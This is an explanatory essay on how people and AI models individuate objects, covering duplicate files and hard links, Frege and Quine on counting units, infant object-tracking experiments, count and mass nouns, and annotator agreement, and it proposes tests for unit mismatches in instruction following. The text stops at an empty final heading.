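# How people and AI models pick out objects differently, and what that does to instruction following

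## What it takes for two parties to mean the same object

A request to do something to an object works only if the person making it and the person or AI model receiving it pick out the same object. If a folder has two file names that lead to a single file, the instruction "remove the duplicates" has two sensible results, because a duplicate could be a second name or a second file. Philosophers use the word "individuation" for determining what counts as one thing, rather than two things or part of a thing. Psychologists have studied how infants and adults do this, and AI researchers now study whether vision and language models do it the same way.

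It is easy to end up with a folder like this one. On Linux and similar systems, a file name is an entry that leads to the file's data, and several names, which Linux users call hard links, can lead to the same data. The standard tool *hardlink(1)* saves space by replacing extra copies of a file with hard links. Suppose someone ran it over a photo collection last year and now wants the duplicates gone. If "duplicate" means a second name for the same data, one of the two names should be deleted, which shortens the listing. But if it means a second copy of the data, the folder contains no duplicates and should be left alone. A user who wants a tidy listing and a user who wants to free disk space could type the same request.

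Programmers who write duplicate finders have had to decide what counts as a duplicate. According to Debian's *jdupes(1)*, the manual page for one such program, names that point to the same area of the disk do not count as duplicates by default, but the option -H makes them count. The user can therefore choose the unit, meaning the kind of thing to count or act on, with a switch. Someone who types a sentence to a model has no such switch and has to remember to specify the unit in words.

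A related mistake can destroy data. *Cautions (or why it's hard to write a dupefinder)*, from the documentation for rmlint, another duplicate finder, describes what happens when a user accidentally gives the program fdupes the same folder twice. Normally fdupes compares inode numbers, which the file system uses to identify files, and filters out the repeat, but the option for finding hard-linked duplicates turns that check off. fdupes then lists the same file as both the copy to keep and the copy to delete, and deletes the only copy. If the file had two hard-linked names, the data would survive under the other name, but here the program reached a single name twice. rmlint uses a stricter rule, counting two results as one only if their inode and device numbers match, their names match, and their parent folders' inode and device numbers match.

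### Four questions, and then an action

Several different things can go wrong in cases like these, and it helps to have a separate question for each.

| Question | Term | In a folder | On a tea table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What belongs together as one thing? | Individuation | Are a photo and its separate caption file one item? | Is the lid part of the teapot? |
| Is this the very thing met before? | Identity | Do these two names lead to one file? | Is this the cup I drank from earlier? |
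| What kind of thing is at issue? | Unit | Names or files? | Cups or place settings? |
| Which thing do the words pick out? | Referent | Which draft is "the test copy"? | Which of three cups is "the cup"? |

The action that follows can fail even when all four questions are answered correctly. The rmlint documentation warns that even a space in a file name can cause trouble. A command to delete a file called "test copy", typed without quotation marks, tries to delete two files called "test" and "copy". Someone who saw only the damage might suspect a misunderstanding of what a file is, when the error was the missing quotation marks.

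In everyday cases, someone who knows what a horse is can usually single out a horse, count horses and tell whether this is yesterday's horse. Philosophers call nouns like "horse" sortals, but they disagree about which of these uses makes a noun a sortal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* entry gives cases where a noun works for one use but not another. One is David Wiggins's example of the Pope's crown, which is made of crowns. The concept of a crown is enough to tell whether this is the same crown as before, but there is no definite answer to how many crowns the Pope has on.

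It is also possible to count objects without being able to recognise them later. You can usually count two horses in a barn because they stand in separate places at the same moment, but their positions don't help you work out whether either horse was there last week. Similarly, a model's correct count of the cups in one photograph is very little evidence of whether it would recognise one of those cups in the next.

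Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can single out a thing without first classifying it as some kind of thing. Research on infants and adults bears on this question, especially studies of Spelke objects (bounded bodies of matter that hold together and move as wholes) and object files (temporary mental records that track one object while its features change).

### Frege's cards

The best-known argument that counting depends on a unit comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who illustrated it with an instruction in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884). Someone given a stone and asked for its weight has everything the task requires, Frege wrote, but someone given a pile of playing cards and asked for its number does not. They could count the cards, the complete packs, or the honour cards in the game of skat, so Frege concluded that "I must add some further word" to complete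 the instruction.

Later writers usually tell the story with a single deck. *Handout for Week 3* (2025), a course handout on the book, lists the possible counts as one deck, four suits, 52 cards and 208 corners. Menzel (1988), in *Frege Numbers and the Relativity Argument*, notes that one could also count the top and bottom halves of cards, then the left and right halves of those, and reach almost any number. Menzel also points out that the version in which someone holds up the deck and asks "how many?" is a retelling. Frege does use those words, but about the moons of a planet.

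Menzel also quotes a remark of Frege's that matters more for comparing people with machines. Frege's pile of cards contained two complete packs, and someone who did not know what a complete pack is would probably find any other number in it before arriving at two. Such a person may see every card and count correctly but still lack the right unit to count, and looking harder will not supply it.

Frege made the same point by noting that one pair of boots can be the same thing to sight and touch as two boots, though one and two are different numbers. A sharper image would not help a vision model choose between counting pairs and counting boots, because the picture is the same either way.

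Frege held that number is objective even though we choose the unit, and he compared it with the North Sea. We decide which stretch of water to call by that name, but once we have drawn the boundary, facts about the water inside it do not depend on us. Likewise, once the unit is cards, 52 is the correct count for a full deck. An experimenter can therefore mark a model's count as correct or incorrect, as long as the question specified a unit.

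Not every word can serve as a unit for counting. According to Frege, a unit must isolate what falls under it in a definite way and must not allow arbitrary division into parts. "Syllables in the word 'three'" passes, since no part of that one syllable is another syllable of the word. "Red" fails, because someone can cut a red cloth into any number of pieces that are all still red. Most philosophers who work with sortals also want to exclude "object" and "thing", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even though both words have plurals and can follow "how many". This complicates testing vision models, since "how many objects are in this picture?" is an obvious question to ask. A model that answers nine where most people answer four may have divided the scene differently, or it may have interpreted an incomplete question in one of several permissible ways.

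### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that pointing can't make up for the missing word, because it also leaves open what counts as one object. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers assent to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. It might even name the single scattered thing that all rabbits together make up, or the general property of being a rabbit. All of these are present wherever there is a rabbit, so the speakers would assent and dissent on exactly the same occasions whichever one the word meant. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and at a part of one.

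Questions about sameness and number could help show what "gavagai" means, but the linguist must ask them in the local language and so must already have translated "same". The linguist might touch a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means a whole rabbit and no if it means a rabbit part. But if the phrase the linguist takes for "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a yes also fits rabbit parts. Quine thought one can always adjust words like "same" in this way to keep any reading of "gavagai". A linguist who settles on "rabbit" is assuming that the speakers are enough like the linguist to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

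Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about how such a word divides up the world, but this is still disputed. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) lists proposed counterexamples from Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, and patches that others have since suggested.

People who test models can use a more modest part of the argument without settling that dispute. If a model answers "rabbit" to every photograph of a rabbit, and to nothing else, its answers fit all of Quine's readings of the word. A tester can learn more by asking for a count when a rabbit is behind a fence post, with its head showing on one side and its tail on the other, because counting rabbits gives one and counting visible pieces gives two. The tester also has an advantage over Quine's linguist, because the model answers in the tester's own language. The tester still has to assume that the model uses "same" and "two" as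 the tester does, which is worth checking on cases where nobody could disagree.

### What goes into a model, and how researchers look inside

A language model receives text as tokens rather than as letters or words. Tokens are chunks of text, often parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, uses this to explain why language models until recently could not say how many r's are in "strawberry", because the user was asking about letters and the model had received larger chunks.

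Many vision models cut an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text.

The model turns each token or patch into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Current models then change the numbers depending on the surroundings. In Barolo's example, "bank" gets one list next to "river" and a quite different one next to "money".

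A model's tokens or patches alone don't show what it treats as an object. A cup in a photograph may cover thirty patches, and a patch at its rim may include part of the table. Researchers have two main tools for testing whether later processing groups those thirty patches as one cup. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activity to see what information they can read from it, such as whether two patches belong to the same cup. An intervention changes the internal activity or the input to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The two answer different questions, since a probe can find information that the model never uses.

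### The hypothesis

A misreading occurs when a model carries out an instruction on something other than what the user meant. A mismatch occurs when the user and the model divide the same scene, text or file system into different things. The central hypothesis is that some misreadings happen because of a mismatch between the model's units and the user's, rather than because the model ignored the request or failed to understand it. Here, "the model's units" means whatever division best fits its answers and actions, whether or not the model has concepts in the way that people do.

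One could test this with the folder of photographs. In a separate session, with no request to delete anything, the tester asks the model how many photos the folder holds and whether two given names lead to the same one. Suppose the model's answers consistently count each name as a photo, while the user counts files. The hypothesis then predicts errors in folders where the two counts differ, and few or none where they agree. When the model errs, it should delete what a careful person who counted names would delete. A model that simply ignores instructions should do about as badly in both kinds of folder, and if the tester finds this, the hypothesis is wrong for that task.

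If adding a sentence that states the unit removes the error, that is weak evidence on its own that the model and the user divide the folder differently. "Duplicates" is ambiguous, and a model might be able to divide the folder either way but have picked the reading this user did not intend. The extra sentence would help that model too. The separate session is there to distinguish a model that divides the folder differently from one that picked the wrong reading. It also needs a human counterpart, because if half the people shown the same folder divide it by name and half by file, a model that does either has not departed from any human standard.

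## How people perceive and track objects

Much of the evidence about how people divide a scene into objects comes from infants a few months old. An adult might separate a cup from its saucer by knowing what cups look like, but a four-month-old knows very few kinds of objects and has no words for them. Any division the infant makes therefore probably rests on something more general than knowledge of particular kinds of objects.

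### Spelke's four principles

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, after whom Spelke objects are named, ran many of these studies. In *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), she argued that people first work out where the surfaces around them lie in three dimensions and how those surfaces move, then group them into objects by four principles.

Cohesion means that two points belong to the same object only if an unbroken stretch of surface connects them. When you lift a cup off its saucer, a gap opens between them, so they are two objects. The principle also applies over time, so if something vanishes in one place and something like it appears elsewhere, with no connected path between the two places, the two things are different objects.

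Boundedness is the converse principle that two points belong to different objects only if no connected surface links them. Two blocks that touch and stay still therefore count as one object, even if one is red and the other blue. Three-month-olds do treat two touching, motionless objects as one unit, even when they differ in colour, texture and shape, although adults see two objects.

According to the principle of rigidity, people see moving objects as keeping their shape whenever the scene allows it. Two surfaces that move differently therefore look like two bodies rather than one that stretches. Spelke and Arlette Streri tested this by touch. They gave four-month-olds a ring to hold in each hand, with a cloth hiding the rings. When the rings moved independently, the infants later looked longer at a display of two connected rings, as if these were new to them.

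The fourth principle, no action at a distance, is that separate objects move independently unless they touch. Two surfaces that move together are therefore parts of one object, unless there is a visible gap between them. Other infants in the ring experiment held rings joined by a rigid link. They never touched the link but later looked longer at separated rings, which suggests that they had felt a single object.

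Shadows break these rules, so they are not Spelke objects, although people can still count them. They blend when they meet, break apart when they cross from one surface to another, and move along with objects they may not touch (Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke, 1998).

The principles also leave some everyday boundaries undecided. A horse and its rider touch and move together, so the four principles don't separate them, and Spelke accepted that people need knowledge of particular kinds of thing to do so. The principles can also divide too much. A bikini lying on a bed is two Spelke objects, though a shop sells it as one item.

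Published lists of these principles differ slightly. Spelke (1994) gives three: cohesion, which now includes boundedness; continuity, which requires an object to trace exactly one connected path; and contact, which means that objects move together if and only if they touch. It includes solidity, the rule that objects do not pass through each other, under continuity, while an earlier list of Spelke's counted it separately. These differences rarely matter for testing a model. SpelkeBench, a test for vision models, relies on the idea common to all the lists, that an object is what moves together.

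### The partly hidden rod

The best-known evidence for the role of motion comes from Kellman and Spelke's *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). They showed four-month-olds a rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid the middle of the rod, leaving only the two ends visible. Adults see one rod, and Kellman and Spelke wanted to know whether the infants saw one rod, two short pieces, or neither.

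Infants can't report what they see, so the experimenters timed how long they looked. Infants look less at a display as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation, and they look longer again when something seems new. Each infant watched the rod and block until looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then removed the block and showed two displays in turn, a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been. Infants who had perceived one connected rod should look longer at the rod with the gap, while those who had perceived two pieces should look longer at the complete rod.

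The table gives the main results from this experiment and a second one with a motionless rod. Each figure is how many seconds longer infants looked at a test rod when they first saw it than in their last look at the earlier display.

| What infants saw first | Complete rod | Rod with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together, middle hidden | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top end moving, bottom end still, middle hidden | 8.2 | 7.9 |
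| Motionless rod, middle hidden | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Motionless complete rod, fully in view | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Motionless broken rod, fully in view | 2.1 | −2.0 |

Infants who had watched the two ends move together treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as new. For half of them, the display was actually two separate pieces moving in step behind the block, so these infants perceived a complete rod that wasn't there. The effect was large but brief, appearing mainly the first time infants saw each test rod.

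The effect disappeared when the rod was motionless, even though its two visible ends lined up and had the same colour and texture. To check whether the infants had looked only at the block and ignored the rod, Kellman and Spelke tested another group with a gap wider than the block, so that parts of the rod that had been visible were now missing. These infants looked longer at the pieces, so they must have noticed the visible ends. The infants seem to have had no definite idea of what lay behind the block, much as an adult doesn't know what is in a closed box.

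According to Spelke, infants of this age can detect whether edges line up and whether a shape is symmetrical, so poor eyesight does not explain the result. They don't use that information to decide which parts belong to the same object. Adults do use it, and readily see a motionless, partly hidden rod as one object. But if the parts of a regular shape split and move in different directions, adults also go by motion rather than colour and form.

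### Object files

People also have to keep track of an object while it moves and changes. In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that people do this with object files. Their evidence came from a task that measures how quickly people name a letter.

Two empty frames appear on a screen, and a preview letter appears briefly in each, say A in the left frame and B in the right. The letters vanish and the frames move to new positions. Then one letter appears in one of the frames, and the viewer names it aloud as fast as possible.

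Suppose the final letter appears in the frame that held A during the preview. People name it fastest if it is A again, more slowly if it is B, and slowest if it is a letter they have not just seen. They name B faster than an unseen letter because they saw B recently. But they saw A equally recently, so recency can't explain why they name A faster than B. The letter's position on the screen can't explain it either, because the frame has moved since the preview. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs concluded that viewers had stored the preview letter in a file for that frame, that the file had moved with the frame, and that viewers consulted it when the final letter appeared.

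The benefit even survives an eye movement, which shifts the whole scene across the retina. In *Roles of Object-File Review and Type Priming in Visual Identification*, viewers previewed the frames at the edge of their vision and then moved their eyes to them. The letters changed during the eye movement. Viewers still benefited from having seen the letter before, and they benefited more when they had seen it in the same frame.

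On this account, when a different letter appears in a frame, the viewer updates the existing file instead of starting a new one. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs illustrated the idea with the onlookers who shout "It's a bird; it's a plane; it's Superman!" The description changes twice, but "it" refers to the same thing in the sky each time.

### Tracking identical things, and how many

In the letter task, viewers could still use features to tell the frames apart, by remembering what each had contained. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm removed that possibility in 1988 with multiple-object tracking. A viewer sees a number of identical items, a few of which are briefly marked as targets. Once the marks are gone, all the items move independently, and the viewer then has to say which ones were the targets. Since the items look the same, only their paths can distinguish them. Adults can usually follow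 about four targets.

Experiments like this bear on the philosophical question of whether people can single out a thing without first classifying it. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, argue that they can, because a viewer can keep track of an object as a separate, lasting thing before recognising what it is. Multiple-object tracking supports part of this argument. The items are all of the same kind, so knowing their kind can't help a viewer tell a target from its neighbours. But the viewers did know they were following shapes on a screen, so the experiment does not show that people can track things without classifying them at all.

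Infants have a similar limit. *Crossing the Boundary* (2025) reviews experiments in which infants of 10 to 12 months watched an adult put crackers into two containers and then crawled to one of them. They reliably chose the larger number with one cracker against two or three, but chose at random with two against four, three against six, and one against four. One against four should be easier than one against three if infants were simply judging which container held more. A common explanation is that infants can maintain about three object files at once and lose all of them when a fourth object arrives. The limit may not extend beyond objects, since *Crossing the Boundary* found no such collapse in infants' memory for sequences of speech.

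A test of whether people and a model pick out the same things should use only a few moving items. If viewers have to follow seven cups, they will make mistakes because they have lost track, and those mistakes are weak evidence of what they count as a cup.

### A duck, a ball and a screen

Adults use an object's kind, as well as its position and path, to keep track of it. If a toy duck comes out from one side of a screen and goes back, and then a ball comes out from the other side, an adult concludes that there are at least two toys. The paths alone would fit a single toy moving behind the screen, but the adult knows that ducks don't turn into balls.

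Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested whether infants draw the same conclusion. They first confirmed that 10-month-olds can use paths alone to tell objects apart. Identical toys came out from behind two screens, at the far left and the far right, but nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenters removed the screens, infants looked longer at a single toy than at two, as if they had expected two.

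The experimenters then used one wide screen with a duck and a ball. Infants like looking at the two toys together more than at either alone. Of 16 infants who saw only the final displays, 12 looked longer at two toys than at one. Infants who expected two toys should be surprised to see only one, which should weaken or reverse this preference. Among 10-month-olds who had watched the duck and ball emerge in turn, 15 of 16 still looked longer at two, so there was no sign that they had expected two. Another 16 infants first saw both toys at the same time, one on each side of the screen, and only 5 of them looked longer at two.

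The 10-month-olds did not conclude that there was a second toy, even though they had noticed that the duck and the ball were different. In a further experiment, infants who kept seeing a duck got bored, while infants who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not.

By 12 months, infants succeeded in Xu and Carey's test with a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book, which parents said their children knew well. After watching two objects emerge in turn, only 4 of 16 12-month-olds looked longer at two objects, compared with 13 of 16 10-month-olds. The older infants might have told the objects apart by kind, such as bottle or ball, or only by properties such as shape. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) describe evidence that infants use kinds. In that evidence, 12-month-olds use a difference in shape between things of different kinds but ignore a similar difference between things of the same kind, such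 as two cups. Cacchione and colleagues add that things of different kinds usually differ in more ways at once, so infants may just need a larger difference.

Many infants start to understand nouns between 10 and 12 months, so learning the word "ball" may be what teaches a child to treat balls as a separate kind of thing. Xu and Carey asked parents which of four words their infants understood. At 10 months, 13 of 23 infants knew at most one, while at 12 months, 11 of 13 knew at least two. This is weak evidence, because many other abilities also improve over those two months. The parents' answers were also unreliable. In one group of 10-month-olds, 59% understood "ball" according to their parents, compared with 8% in another group of the same age.

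In experiments, infants of about nine months succeeded when the experimenter named the objects, which is better evidence that words help. However, monkeys and apes, which have no nouns, also use differences in features to work out how many objects there are. Words may help human infants acquire this ability earlier, but they can't be the only way to acquire it.

Researchers also dispute whether 10-month-olds really lack the ability. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, argue that Xu and Carey's task is hard because infants have to remember one event, with the screen in place, and compare it with a second event in which the screen is gone. Infants do better when they only have to judge whether a single continuous event makes sense. For example, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that infants notice something wrong when a large ball goes behind a screen too narrow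 to hide two balls and a small ball comes out. But they also report that 12-month-olds who have learned that size matters in events of that type can still fail to use a difference in size to work out that there are two objects.

### The view that features come first

Spelke, Xu and Carey all assume that infants begin with objects and learn about kinds later. Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel (2020) argue in *Coming from a world without objects* that infants instead start with features, such as colours, shapes and patterns of change, and learn which patterns usually follow which. In their view, infants only later come to identify a thing as the same one by where it is and how it got there. Learning to use "this" and "that" may bring about the change, because the right word depends on where the speaker is standing, not on what the thing looks like.

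An infant who is surprised by the same events as an adult might still divide the world differently, as with Quine's rabbit. When the two identical toys come out from behind separate screens, an adult thinks of two toys, but an infant might have learned only that scenes with this layout usually end with a toy-shaped patch on each side. Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel point to neural networks that predict the next frames of a video without explicitly representing objects. This shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not that infants have one.

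*Why Not Just Features* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020) disputes a theory that gives infants two systems, one that keeps object files and one that predicts physical events from features. According to the theory, when two different balls come out in turn, the object-file system registers one object and the physical system registers two, so the infant forms no expectation. The paper reports that the physical system alone predicts the results of five of the six types of experiment the theory covers. In the sixth, the two-ball case, neither system predicts the result by itself. The paper concludes that object files do not help explain the results.

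This argument is weaker than the score suggests. In the theory they criticise, the physical system gets its information from the object files, so its successes don't show that it could work without them. They explain the two balls by saying that infants are not yet familiar with that kind of change, but unless someone measures familiarity separately, this could explain almost any failure. However, the infant experiments do rely heavily on looking times, and a long look may reflect a preference for certain patterns rather than a belief about how many objects there are.

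Both papers propose experiments that could settle the matter, using objects that look exactly alike. In one, a child plays with several identical toy fire engines, only one of which has a working siren. The child then has to put them away in a box that someone will shake, and can choose a box with compartments that keep the toys apart or one without. A child who thinks of the siren engine as one particular thing, which could get lost among its doubles, should prefer the compartments, while a child who goes by features alone has no reason to prefer either box. In another experiment, the child has to pick out from a set of identical toys the one that an adult gave them earlier.

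Success in either task would be strong evidence that a child can think of a particular object apart from its features. Failure would be harder to interpret, because choosing the right box also takes planning, and a one-year-old might know which toy is special without foreseeing the mix-up. This dispute about infants doesn't affect the adult standard for judging a model, because adults can follow identical moving items.

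### What a comparison can take from this

People track objects mainly by continuity in space and time, and often treat an object as the same one even when its features change. Suppose a video shows a red cup that turns blue in full view while it slides along a table, and a new red cup then appears at the other end. Asked to pick up the cup that was there at the start, someone who goes by continuity picks the blue cup, while a model that matches by appearance picks the red one. Testing for this difference requires video, because a single photograph doesn't show the motion.

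The tester should still show the video to people first, because they don't always treat something that moves continuously as the same object. Xu and Carey borrow an example from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, in which a crusher turns a car into a lump of metal and plastic. The material follows one continuous path, but most people would say that at some point the car stops existing. An object's kind also affects which changes matter. A plant that is bigger than it was last month may be the same plant, but a bigger chair must be a different chair. What people count after something breaks also depends on the words in the question and why they are counting.

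The 10-month-olds who noticed the change from duck to ball still did not expect two toys, so testing whether a model notices a change is not enough to establish how many objects it represents. A model that correctly reports "the cup was red and is now blue" has shown that it registers the change, but the tester has to ask separately whether the scene contains one cup or two.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to a folder of files, because a file has no visible path through space and the experiments all used things people could see or touch. Someone who renames a file and then edits it may still think of it as the same file, much as a viewer treats a frame as the same object when the letter in it changes. This is a guess by analogy, so a tester who wants a human standard for files will have to collect it from people working with files.

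## How words and purposes change what people count as one

If a picture shows two forks, each broken into two pieces, most adults say there are two forks, but most young children say there are four. The psychologists Shipley and Shepperson reported this in 1990, using displays such as three whole cars and one car in two pieces. Children as old as five often counted each piece of the broken car separately, whether the experimenter asked about "the cars" or "the things".

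Wagner and Carey (2003), in *Individuation of objects and events*, repeated the experiment with pictures on a computer screen. Three-year-olds counted the pieces of a broken object as one object 19% of the time, four-year-olds 11% and five-year-olds 35%, compared with 90% for adults. Most people at every age kept to one way of counting, whichever noun they heard. A picture of a split fork can look like a whole fork with something in front of its middle. This could explain why adults usually counted the pieces as one, but it would make the children's answers more surprising.

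These children had known words like "car" for years, so a missing word can't explain their answers. Wagner and Carey suggest that people automatically track objects by position and path, as in the object-file experiments. On this account, people can always count two separated pieces as two things, and counting them as one fork takes an extra step.

Children can count units other than whole objects when the words name them clearly. When asked to count the wings in a picture of butterflies, five-year-olds did so as reliably as adults, and three-year-olds usually counted wings too. Collections were harder, and children whom Wagner and Carey asked to count families or piles counted the individual people or books 40% of the time. Wagner and Carey think a broken fork is especially hard because half a fork has no obvious name and "thing" doesn't specify any unit.

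The same problem arises with events. In one cartoon, a rabbit hops twice and then hops into a hole, and later repeats the sequence, making six hops in total, two of them into the hole. When asked a question that named a goal, such as hopping into the hole, adults almost always counted completed goals, while children did so 57% of the time. Someone who asks an AI model how often it tried to send a file could likewise mean every attempt or every batch of attempts.

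Mandarin-speaking children also change how they count pieces as they get older. In *Portioning-Out and Individuation in Mandarin Non-interrogative wh-Pronominal Phrases*, Huang, Ursini and Meroni (2021) told a story in which Mummy Giraffe eats a watermelon in one gulp, while Baby Giraffe cuts one in half and eats the halves one by one. A puppet then said that they had eaten the same number of watermelons. Five-year-olds accepted this kind of statement on 35% of trials, six-year-olds on 90% and adults on 95%. One child who rejected it explained that Baby Giraffe had eaten "two watermelons". The younger children could compare numbers, because they always rejected the statement when one character had bought two whole watermelons and the other one.

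### Shoes, toothpaste and furniture

English grammar often shows whether to count things or measure an amount. Count nouns, such as "shoe", have a plural and can follow a number. Mass nouns, such as "toothpaste", usually can't, so a speaker has to add a word like "tube" to count toothpaste. Quine thought only count nouns come with a way of dividing up what they refer to. "Furniture" is a problem for this view, because it has the grammar of a mass noun but refers to separate pieces, and half a chair is not furniture. Linguists call such words object-mass nouns.

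In *Quantity judgments and individuation*, Barner and Snedeker (2005) tested how adults and four-year-olds understand the three types. They showed participants two characters, one with a single large item and the other with three small ones that contained less material in total, and asked who had more. The table shows how often participants chose the character with the three small items.

| Type of noun | Example | Adults | Four-year-olds |
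|---|---|---|---|
| Count | "more shoes" | 100% | 89% |
| Object-mass | "more furniture" | 97% | 95% |
| Substance-mass | "more toothpaste" | 0% | 9% |

People judged who had more furniture by number, as they did with shoes, even though "furniture" is a mass noun. But grammar did matter for words that can be either count or mass, such as "string" and "stone". Adults asked "Who has more strings?" judged by number 97% of the time, while adults who saw the same pictures but were asked "Who has more string?" did so 3% of the time.

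The review *Encoding individuals in language using syntax, words, and pragmatic inference* argues that speakers of every language have the same possible meanings available, and that grammar lets them select one. On this view, the plural doesn't make people see separate strings. Evidence from Japanese and Mandarin supports this, because neither language has the English distinction between count and mass nouns, yet their speakers also compare furniture by number. An English speaker who picks the one long string as "more string" can presumably still see that the other character has three pieces.

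This matters for testing a model because a small change in wording can change the correct answer. "Which folder has more songs?" is about the number of songs, while "Which folder has more music?" might be about playing time. If a model gives the same answer to both when people would give different ones, it may have missed the change of unit, even if it can identify every song.

### When the purpose decides

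Sometimes the words don't specify the unit, and listeners work it out from the situation. In another of Huang, Ursini and Meroni's stories, Rabbit eats two big carrots and is full, while Horse eats two small carrots and is still hungry. A puppet says that they ate the same, using a Mandarin phrase that could mean either the same number or the same amount. Adults accepted such statements 20% of the time. In a different story, each bird makes a fairy either two large paper gifts or two small ones, and the fairy loves them all. Adults accepted the same kind of statement about this story 98% of the time.

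Huang and colleagues removed this difference by adding the classifier *ge*, which signals that individual items are being counted. Adults then accepted every statement in both stories. Without *ge*, the purpose of the carrots or the gifts usually determined their answers, although four of the 20 adults judged by number both times.

Purpose has less influence when the noun already suggests a unit. The linguist James McCawley argued in 1975 that a bed, a sofa, a desk, a table and two chairs can be more furniture than ten pieces made up of chairs, magazine racks, coffee tables and a lamp, because the six pieces furnish a home better. Le, Bale and Barner tested this idea in *Who Has More Furniture?* (2025) with a comparison between ten identical items and five different ones. Half of the participants first heard about a purpose, such as furnishing a penguin's new home.

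Most people still chose by number. English speakers chose the varied set 22% of the time when they had heard a purpose and 14% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. French speakers chose it 31% and 11% of the time. When Le and colleagues analysed the two languages together, the effect of purpose was clear. Purpose had about as much effect on count nouns as on object-mass nouns.

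A stranger purpose might have a larger effect. Barner and Snedeker discuss someone who wants silverware as cannon ammunition and so cares about the total amount of metal, not the number of forks. They argue that this person no longer thinks of it as silverware but as stuff to fire. That is a reasonable defence of their account of the noun, but an assistant who brought the gunner 50 teaspoons instead of 20 heavy ladles would still have chosen wrongly, because the ladles contain more metal.

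### Pieces that fit together

Even when adults know exactly what to count, the way the pieces fit together can slightly skew their quick estimates. In *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation*, Guan, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2026) showed people two displays of shapes like puzzle pieces, each for one second, and asked which had more pieces. Both displays included pairs of pieces separated by a gap. The two pieces in each pair would fit together in one display but not in the other.

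If fit made no difference, people would have judged the display with fitting pieces to be smaller half the time. They did 51.5% of the time. This bias is tiny, but with 177 people it was too consistent to be chance.

Some participants might have thought that "piece" meant a completed pair, so in a second experiment the researchers called each piece a "blicket" and told people that every individual piece counted as one. Before starting, participants had to give the exact number of blickets in five practice displays, and anyone who made three mistakes could not continue. The bias was still 51.5%. The bias was the same when the researchers shifted the pieces in each pair so that their edges no longer lined up.

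In a fourth experiment, all the pieces were ones that fit together, but in one display they faced away from each other. People judged the display with inward-facing pieces to have fewer pieces 59.1% of the time. A display of outward-facing pieces looked as numerous as one of inward-facing pieces when it had about 6% fewer. Turning the pieces also changes the outline of each pair, so some of this larger effect may come from shape rather than from whether the pieces could join.

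Guan and colleagues think people automatically see the whole that two pieces could make and sometimes count the pieces as one object. But the participants who passed the blicket training could count the pieces correctly when they had time. A tester who wants to know what people count as one should therefore let them look for as long as they like. Otherwise the human standard will include errors that people would correct if they looked again.

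### How far adults agree

People who label images for AI research disagree even when they have time and training. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase. These phrases are often ambiguous. "Mouse" could mean the animal or the computer device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. So for their main test images, the researchers had three people outline the matching objects independently, without seeing the model's answers.

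The annotators sometimes disagreed about how many houses, broccoli pieces or swim fins an image showed, and in one case about whether a vehicle was a Jeep. The researchers scored agreement by combining whether two people agreed that the phrase applied with how closely their outlines matched, with 100 as perfect agreement. The score was 76.2 when they compared the two most similar annotations for each image and phrase, and 55.5 when they compared two picked at random.

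Only part of this 20-point gap comes from different ideas of what counts as one thing. Choosing the best of three pairs also hides careless mistakes, and the score falls when two people draw the edge of the same house slightly differently. The gap still shows how much the scoring rule matters. Carion and colleagues compare the model's answer with all three annotations and keep the best match, so a fair human score also uses the best match. On the full set of test images, the model scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8. Comparing the model's 54.1 with the 55.5 for random pairs would wrongly suggest that it had almost caught up with people.

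Phrases from real conversations are even harder. In *MM-Conv* (Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues, 2026), people wearing virtual-reality headsets described the objects in a simulated apartment to a partner. Other people, recruited online, later saw a still image from the speaker's viewpoint and a transcript with one phrase highlighted, and clicked on the object they thought the phrase referred to. Three people judged each example.

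Full phrases, such as "the black sofa in the corner", are meant to identify an object by themselves. Partial phrases, such as "the yellowish one", need context to do so. The table shows how often people clicked on the right object, with the rate of majority agreement in brackets.

| Phrase | Sentence alone | With earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 73% (74%) | 62% (61%) |
| Partial | 48% (47%) | 61% (62%) |
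| Pronoun, such as "it" | 37% (33%) | 55% (55%) |

The earlier conversation helped with partial phrases and pronouns but made full phrases harder, perhaps because people then considered other objects mentioned in it. The majority figures probably include only majorities for the right object, since they are so close to the accuracy figures. In a separate analysis, Deichler and colleagues found that all three people chose the same object, right or wrong, 75% to 83% of the time.

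People therefore agreed with one another more often than they identified the object the speaker meant. When all three missed it, they had all chosen the same other object about 30% of the time. A model that made the same choice would be wrong about the speaker's meaning, but it would have understood the phrase as other people did. The people clicking had less information than the speaker's partner, who could follow the speaker's movements. These figures are a fair standard for a model that sees the same still images, but they underestimate how well people understand each other in person.

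### Scoring a model when people disagree

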